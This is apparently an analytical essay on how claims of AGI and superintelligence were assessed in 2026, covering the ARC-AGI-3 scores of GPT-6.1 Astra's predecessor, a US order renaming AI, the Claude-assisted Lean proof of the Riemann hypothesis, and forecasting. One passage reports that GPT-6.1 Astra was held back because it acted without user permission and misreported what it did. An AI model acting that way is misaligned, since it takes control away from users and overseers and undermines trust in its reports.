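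Brockman was vaguer when journalists pressed him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

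Only Brockman's personal remark is a claim that AGI exists, since an "AGI era" could begin before any system qualifies as AGI. His prediction about how people will look back is a forecast of perception that nobody can check for years. The Swiss newspaper Blick complained in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that nobody can refute a claim of AGI as long as AGI is a feeling.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is useful evidence about perception dates because few people have had more reason to watch for such a moment. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman considered the mechanism a detail. In his view, a system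 counts if it can learn from and adapt to its users, even if only by writing notes to itself.

On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. The head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since OpenAI is one of Nvidia's major partners. His post is weak evidence about the model, because he would have had the same reason to write it if Astra had been only a modest improvement.

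### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. In March, Fortune (2026) described the foundation's puzzles as surprisingly difficult for the best models, although people usually grasp the pattern in seconds.

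ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore counts moves as well as successes. The foundation set the human standard by having about 500 members of the public play the test's games and taking, for each level, the median number of moves among those who finished it.

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game, and these two differ in what they preserve between requests. Astra reasons before it moves, in a form that outsiders can't see. The Standard harness doesn't preserve this hidden reasoning, so Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

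ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures are the best result from each column, at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Effort hardly mattered when Astra could keep its reasoning, but when it could not, the scores ranged over 45 points. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be partly because a model that does no hidden reasoning has none to lose between moves.

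ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because they all play under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. With that harness, Astra more than doubled the previous record of 30.2%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking. IEEE Spectrum warns that a test taker may look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar, and the Standard harness could be causing that kind of error. The choice of harness also raises the same issue that Brockman and his interviewer disagreed about. Someone who thinks stored notes and saved reasoning are a poor substitute for learning will put less weight on 99.9% than Brockman does.

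Neither score shows that Astra is superhuman at these games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the testers were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, and beating the best of them would be harder than beating the median.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world. The foundation had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not move that threshold after seeing the result. It also acknowledged that its staff had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could complete the games.

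### Astra and the other proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests of AGI that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Many of the older proposals are very different from modern benchmarks. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar home. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether machines could do the jobs people are paid to do. Some of these tests would require a robot body, and several proposed measures have never been tried on Astra. For Turing's imitation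 game and the Lovelace Test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The society also distinguishes between what each system did. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. OpenAI can therefore do things that Astra has not shown it can do alone. This matters because the usual definitions of AGI, like the Metaculus questions, require one system to have all the abilities.

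For Astra itself, the comparison includes these scores, mostly reported by OpenAI.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
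| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Without human scores for comparison, these results don't show whether Astra beats people on average, at most tasks or at every task. A score of 41% would be superhuman on a test where the best people get 30%, but poor on one where most people get 90%. For the same reason, the percentages don't show that Astra is superb at mathematics and mediocre at office work.

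One entry in the society's list does include a rule for deciding whether a system qualifies. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks, and said that succeeding at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. They predate Astra, so he can't fairly be accused of inventing a new standard to exclude it.

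### What the critics objected to

In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh, now chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and offered to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is applying the strictest rule, under which one bad failure disqualifies a system. He may well be right about the failures, but Brockman had not claimed that Astra matched people at everything. Under OpenAI's charter, a system only has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work to count as AGI.

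Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also criticized that definition. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward, and she asked why it should mark the threshold for general intelligence. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good argument against Brockman's claim, but it would apply equally to a much more capable system.

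Marcus' first response to Astra was warmer than his response to Huang. The Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, started by gleem, quotes him calling Astra "pretty impressive" and probably a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because Astra had built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long argued AI should. ARC Prize had found such models in Astra's notes, which recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact algebra.

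Before Astra appeared, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argued that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Astra's result weakens that objection a little, because ARC-AGI-3 tests flexibility with games the player has never seen, but it doesn't show flexibility in the real world.

OpenAI's charter definition allows a more specific check of the claim. Business Standard divides it into two requirements, that the system outperform people at most kinds of valuable work and that it work autonomously. An opinion piece in Infobae, an Argentine news site, reviews evidence on both. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, judges compare work by AI and by experienced professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking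 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons. That comes close to meeting the first requirement, although the figure includes ties and the test used only tasks with complete instructions.

The second requirement, that the system be "highly autonomous", is harder to assess. On 28 September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Infobae's writer takes this as a sign that nobody can yet leave such systems alone with a job. Read literally, though, the charter does not require obedience, and a system that acts without permission has plenty of autonomy. The failure counts against the AGI claim only if "highly autonomous" includes being trustworthy, which the definition does not specify.

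People who agree that AGI has arrived may mean different things by it. The consultancy Forrester accepted the label in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but its first stage of AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind's grid would classify a system limited to one domain as narrow. A tally of who thinks AGI exists would count Forrester and Huang together, although Forrester is claiming much less.

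### The panel that was to verify AGI

A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft. At first, OpenAI's own board was to make that decision, but in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. That requirement lasted a few months.

Unlike in most ways of settling the question, the parties to this arrangement had money at stake on opposite sides. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to present the best evidence for its case. The panel would still have had to interpret a definition as loose as "most economically valuable work", and the verdict of a few experts would not have shown what most experts thought.

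The arrangement ended before it could be applied to Astra. The April 2026 contract removed those stakes, as Brockman confirmed at the briefing, so there is no longer a contractual reason for a panel to verify a declaration of AGI or for Microsoft to contest one. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has no reason not to use it. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

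### The order that renamed AI

Donald Trump proposed a new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He then held a vote on his social network Truth Social. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". Voters could not choose to keep the old name. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that "super intelligence" was already a technical term.

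On 29 September Trump signed the executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) and reprinted in full by Hindustan Times. The order justifies the new name on the grounds that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when the field was named. It says current systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and "increasingly" represent a new era of Super Intelligence. The order does not claim that any system outperforms the best human experts. According to Hindustan Times, the change was also meant to improve AI's image at a time when many Americans blame it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

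The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

The order defines Super Intelligence with the definition Congress had already given for artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises it as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This sets no minimum level of ability. An email spam filter qualifies, because people give it the objective of catching junk and it predicts which messages are junk. Programs that recommend films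 also qualify, so by this definition the capability date for Super Intelligence was decades ago.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. He also had to assess whether this definition should change or replace the existing definition of AI, list the other laws that would need amending, and recommend any further action by the president. The proposed definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, which are amplifying human ingenuity and making new achievements possible. A definition that did so might therefore not require a system to be better than people at anything.

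No news outlet appears to have reported whether Kratsios met the 28 November deadline. The order required him to send the proposal to the president, but not to publish it. The borrowed definition remains in force until Congress or the president adopts another.

That Saturday, Trump also complained on Truth Social that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", and wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he didn't say who would have to use the term. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost analysis and could face a First Amendment challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*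 (2026).

Infobae reports that on 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order for state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In October, Trump called his new term "highly accepted" and declared anyone who used the old one "THE ENEMY". But two months after Newsom's order, Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* judged that Trump's term had not gained acceptance.

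### A question that would resolve wrongly

Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster wants to predict when the US government will see AI as superintelligent, and asks, "In October 2026, will most new federal web pages about AI use the term 'superintelligence' or 'super intelligence'?" To settle the question, someone picks 1,000 of these pages at random and counts how many use either term. The figures below are invented. For the last row, a reader checks what each page claims, regardless of its wording.

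| Of 1,000 new federal web pages about AI | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use "superintelligence" or "super intelligence" | 10 | 870 |
| Use only "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 990 | 130 |
| Claim that a system far outperforms the best experts at nearly all intellectual work | 4 | 4 |

The question resolves yes. A forecaster who had given it a 2% chance because she expected no great change in AI or in officials' opinion of it would get a Brier score of (0.02 − 1)² ≈ 0.96, almost the worst possible, even though she was right about both. If the question had depended on a majority in the last row, it would have resolved no, and the same forecast would have scored a nearly perfect 0.0004.

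The first two rows also suggest that something other than belief has changed. The new term gained 860 pages and the old one lost exactly 860, as happens when writers swap one word for another. If officials had come to think that AI was far better than experts, more pages would probably have said so, and writers would have had little reason to drop the term "AI".

Counting how often each term appears can miss a real change in opinion or suggest one that hasn't happened. If every official in California became convinced next year that a system was superintelligent, the state's agencies might still write "artificial intelligence", because Newsom's order requires it. Excluding government documents would only partly solve the problem, because company reports would switch as abruptly as federal websites if the SEC imposed the new term. People who are free to choose may also use the term to show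 their political loyalties. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, The Straits Times reports, while the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anything said by anyone who backed the new term.

Polls can have the same problem. Cybernews defined superintelligence for the researchers it polled in October, but an American asked only "Does super intelligence exist?" may now reasonably take it to mean "Does AI exist?" and answer yes. That answer would be correct under the order's definition, but it wouldn't show how capable the person thinks AI is.

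## November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and the claim that superintelligence had arrived

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day, and on 22 November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Musk was responding to something an AI system had helped to do, whereas Trump's order in September had changed only what officials call AI. The dispute that followed was about how far ability in mathematics carries over to everything else.

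### What the hypothesis states

A zero of a function is an input at which the function equals 0, so the function x − 4 has one zero, at x = 4. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane and which has infinitely many zeros. Some of them are the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann believed that all the others lie on one vertical line, as The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* explains, and this belief is called the Riemann hypothesis. The line consists of the points whose first coordinate is ½.

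The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians use a formula to estimate how many primes lie below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and it can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the given number. A single zero off the line would eventually produce much larger errors.

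Most mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and many had proved other theorems that depended on it. The news in November was therefore that somebody had a proof, rather than that the hypothesis was true.

### Why people had named it in advance

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, recalls an example from Bostrom's 2014 book in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Bostrom wanted to show that a harmless-sounding goal could lead to catastrophe. His example doesn't show what a proof would reveal about a weaker system, because the AI in it is already superintelligent at the start.

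Yudkowsky came closer to naming a warning sign. In December 2024 he asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way now, because the news was bound to come. After Alpöge's announcement he wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the later post (Mowshowitz quotes both), he compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a huge amount of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need 90%. He treats the proof as a warning about what could follow, which is a weaker claim than Musk's.

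In a March 2026 interview that Lee quotes, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a reason for choosing this problem. He said mathematicians prize it partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody has linked.

Because the Riemann hypothesis was chosen beforehand, an objection to many earlier results doesn't apply to it. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, so an AI could solve whichever ones happened to suit it, and enthusiasts could then call those the important ones.

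### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge posted a four-page note and a very large amount of code, but no written proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of points that solve an equation. It starts with a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of those points. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 20 times over at each point, there can be at most 50 points. Constructing the repeated zeros takes a form of calculus. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method doesn't carry over to the original problem.

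Alpöge writes that he found a promising combination of ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards something similar for whole numbers. A chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced Stepanov's repeats. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that one line to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar surprises. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

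Most of what outsiders know about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic and published the day after its shares began trading. He says a cynical reading of the timing is false. He has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, although Claude clearly did not work autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He also used an unreleased version of the model, so nobody outside the company can try to repeat the work.

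In a footnote that supports his account, he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". It would be strange for him to have invented an argument that he can't yet follow.

### A check that took a day

Mathematicians have good reason to distrust announcements about the Riemann hypothesis. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, presented what he called a simple proof, which other mathematicians did not accept. Alpöge's claim was much easier to check because he had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The code was about 17 million lines long.

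On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that the proof was correct. Mathlib is the shared mathematics library that Lean's users maintain. The statement rests on four conditions.

| Condition | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
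| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Every step is valid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, so the first condition is especially important. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge did not choose the wording of the statement he had to prove. Forecasters also want resolution criteria to be set in advance and independently. People accepted the result within a day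 largely because they had agreed beforehand on what would count as a proof, and no such agreement exists on what would count as superintelligence.

The remaining risk is a bug that all the checkers share. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs showing that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

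The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalized version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all five theorems in the release. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The verdict comes from the checking programs rather than from Claude, his scripts are public, and Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did his own checks.

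Alpöge conceded that the code was "full of garbage" and expected others to simplify it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, and a more readable one of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that the compact version proves the same five statements and that six checkers had accepted it.

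### What people still have to understand

A computer can accept a proof that no person understands. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said he was "super excited" by the proof, though he called its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying". He also pointed out that nobody can yet follow the whole argument, and the article adds that no journal had yet published a complete readable account. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge has since explained that the 250,000-page length several news reports gave for a written version was a joke.

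The most detailed guide so far is a 265-page draft that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three companies' AI models. It translates much of the argument into classical language, but the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the draft does not prove outright. The Lean code contains the whole proof, so these gaps are only in the draft's explanation.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the result counts as mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. She has a point if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but a claim about what a system can do depends on whether it gets the result.

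The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also cares whether people understand the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. If a journal published the proof in 2027, the institute could not consider a prize before 2029. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement historic but says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

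People and institutions recognize even a single theorem at different times. Alpöge says he made the discovery late on 15 November, Lean's experts certified it six days later, and the institute may take years to recognize it.

A second proposed proof appeared within hours of the first. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a version covering an even wider family of functions, and had planned another year of revision. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, feared that if he and Masullo stayed silent, people would conclude that human creativity now requires AI. They released the 940-page draft early, through the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. On page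 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros, and the manuscript is so far a strategy that may or may not work.

### What forecasters had expected

In July, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz, who reports both dates, thinks the displayed forecast lagged behind what people believed because many participants rarely update. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Superforecasters working with the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

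Claude's own forecast was worse. When a user asked about a proof within a 40-day window, Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A median date of mid-2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% for a 40-day window, if a proof is equally likely at any time. Claude later concluded that its main error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since a person who asks about such a short window may already know something.

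Forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

LEAP's experts look better, having given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September might already have been enough, but mathematicians have not verified it with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. If a verified proof is sufficient, the event happened more than 13 years before the deadline, but if the Clay Institute has to accept the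 proof first, the question is still open.

The proof came within the forecast period, so the experts' 60% forecast has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If the 60% is spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, it comes to 4 percentage points a year, so the experts would have given only a small chance to a proof by the end of 2026. But events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so one early proof doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

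One event can still change how much a reader should trust one forecaster relative to another. Suppose Ann gave the proof a 2% chance by the end of 2026, Ben gave it 20%, and the reader had trusted them equally. The proof was ten times as likely on Ben's view as on Ann's, so the reader should now put about 91% of her trust in Ben and 9% in Ann. She can't conclude that Ben is well calibrated, because he may give 20% to every surprising event. To find out, she would need to check whether about a fifth of his 20% forecasts come true.

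Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as they look. If the Olympiad medal and the solution of another Millennium problem had been independent events, with chances of 2.3% and 10%, both would have happened only about once in 430 tries. They weren't independent, because underestimating how fast AI was learning to prove theorems would cause both errors. Together, the two misses are good evidence that superforecasters underrated AI in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about their forecasts for robots or for what an expert panel will agree on.

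The proof should also matter less to people who already expected it. Mowshowitz says it mostly didn't change his mind, because earlier advances in mathematics already had. But in a real-money market, the implied chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low.

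### "Has arrived" and "is arriving"

On 22 November, Musk replied on X to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis and the value of a trillion-dollar AI company. According to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technology accelerates. Musk didn't say which model was superintelligent and offered no evidence beyond the proof.

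Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of recordings to train on and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes his critics. One said that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Another said that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and are superhuman drivers. The second objection doesn't refute LeCun, because a car can be safer than a person in the cities where it operates and useless elsewhere.

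LeCun was using the example of the learner driver years before the proof, so he did not invent a new standard to dismiss it. How much the example matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition covers cognitive fields, so a system could meet it and still be bad at folding laundry. LeCun's remark about 20 hours is harder to set aside, because learning quickly from little experience is a cognitive ability, and ARC Prize includes it in its definition of AGI. Most definitions of superintelligence count only finished performance and ignore how much practice the system needed.

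Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, said more cautiously that superintelligence is arriving. He thinks AI may soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research, according to Zoom Tech's French podcast *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*. LeCun's list of present failures doesn't contradict this, because Wang is making a forecast.

People who judge AI by what prominent figures say heard opposite answers within hours. The exchange probably did little to bring the public closer to agreement, and it doesn't show how many people side with either man.

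### From one proof to general superintelligence

Musk gave no argument, but getting from the proof to his conclusion takes at least five premises:

1. The proof is correct.
2. Claude supplied ideas that were essential to it.
3. Finding those ideas took more mathematical ability than the best humans have.
4. A system that good at mathematics is about as good in other cognitive fields.
5. It is far ahead of the best humans in practically all of those fields.

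The Lean checks make it almost certain that the proof is correct. Claude's contribution is probable but less certain, because the evidence for it is mainly Alpöge's word. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the record of the work, or by giving the same model to other number theorists and to people with no training in the field to see how far each group gets. If only someone like Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since his youth, can get such a proof out of Claude, then the superhuman mathematician is the two of them together.

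The claim that the work exceeded human ability rests on the problem having gone unsolved for 167 years. That figure exaggerates the effort, because many experts saw no way to attack the problem and spent little time on it, according to International Business Times. If the strategy in Masullo's draft works, one person without AI was perhaps a year from a proof, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed. Even then, doing in months what took a gifted specialist twelve years would be superhuman by most standards. It seems fair to call Claude superhuman at finding proofs of this kind under an expert's guidance. It may not be superhuman at the rest of a mathematician's job, such as explaining proofs. Alpöge released only code, partly because he did not want a machine-written explanation attached to the problem.

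The step from mathematics to other fields is the weakest, and Lee's two readings of the event differ on it. In the first, the proof is a sign that AI is terrifyingly close to the superintelligence Bostrom and Yudkowsky have warned about. In the second, the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and people will live with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

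The second reading has a plausible mechanism. A proof checker gives a fast and reliable verdict, so a developer can train a model on an enormous number of attempts, and the model can discard those that fail. A wedding planner can't test seating plans this way, because the same wedding can't be repeated. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which is a much narrower range than practically every cognitive field. It would include much of programming and engineering, but not obviously fiction, negotiation or law.

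Only evidence from the other fields can show whether AI has a large lead in them. METR found that models are weaker at work requiring judgment, which doesn't suggest a large lead everywhere. However, that finding was about different models from the one Alpöge used, so a wide lead is possible but unproven.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why we can't use the proof to decide between Lee's readings. Suppose someone initially considers three possibilities and thinks a proof by now would be equally likely under the first two.

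| Possibility | Belief before the proof | Chance of a proof by now | Belief after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is superintelligent in general | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| AI is superhuman in mathematics and a few similar fields | 35% | 80% | 86% |
| Neither | 60% | 1% | 2% |

The proof nearly eliminates the third possibility and more than doubles belief in general superintelligence. But the narrower explanation remains seven times as likely as the general one. That ratio can change only with a result that is much more likely under one explanation than the other, such as AI consistently beating the best negotiators and novelists in blind comparisons.

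Wang's claim depends on a different premise, that the ability to find such proofs also speeds up AI research. Lee thinks the mathematics involved resembles some of the work that makes models more capable, but says nobody knows for sure. Proving a theorem may be a lot like finding a more efficient training algorithm, but it is less like choosing which experiments deserve scarce computing time. Despite the redactions, METR's measurement of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated is more direct evidence of whether that premise is true than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is.

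## Writing and answering a forecast question about perception

In November, Musk and LeCun gave opposite verdicts on the same proof, and NDTV pointed out that superintelligence has no universally agreed threshold. A forecast question can avoid that dispute by specifying in advance who will judge and what the organisers will ask them.

### A loose question and a precise one

Suppose someone asks, "Will AI be widely seen as superintelligent by 2030?" When the time comes, one forecaster cites federal websites, which use the term "Super Intelligence" because of Trump's order. Another cites a poll in which 12% of adults say that AI is far better than experts, and a third cites a survey in which 55% of researchers agree. Forecasters can't tell from the question which of these counts, or whether "by 2030" includes the year 2030.

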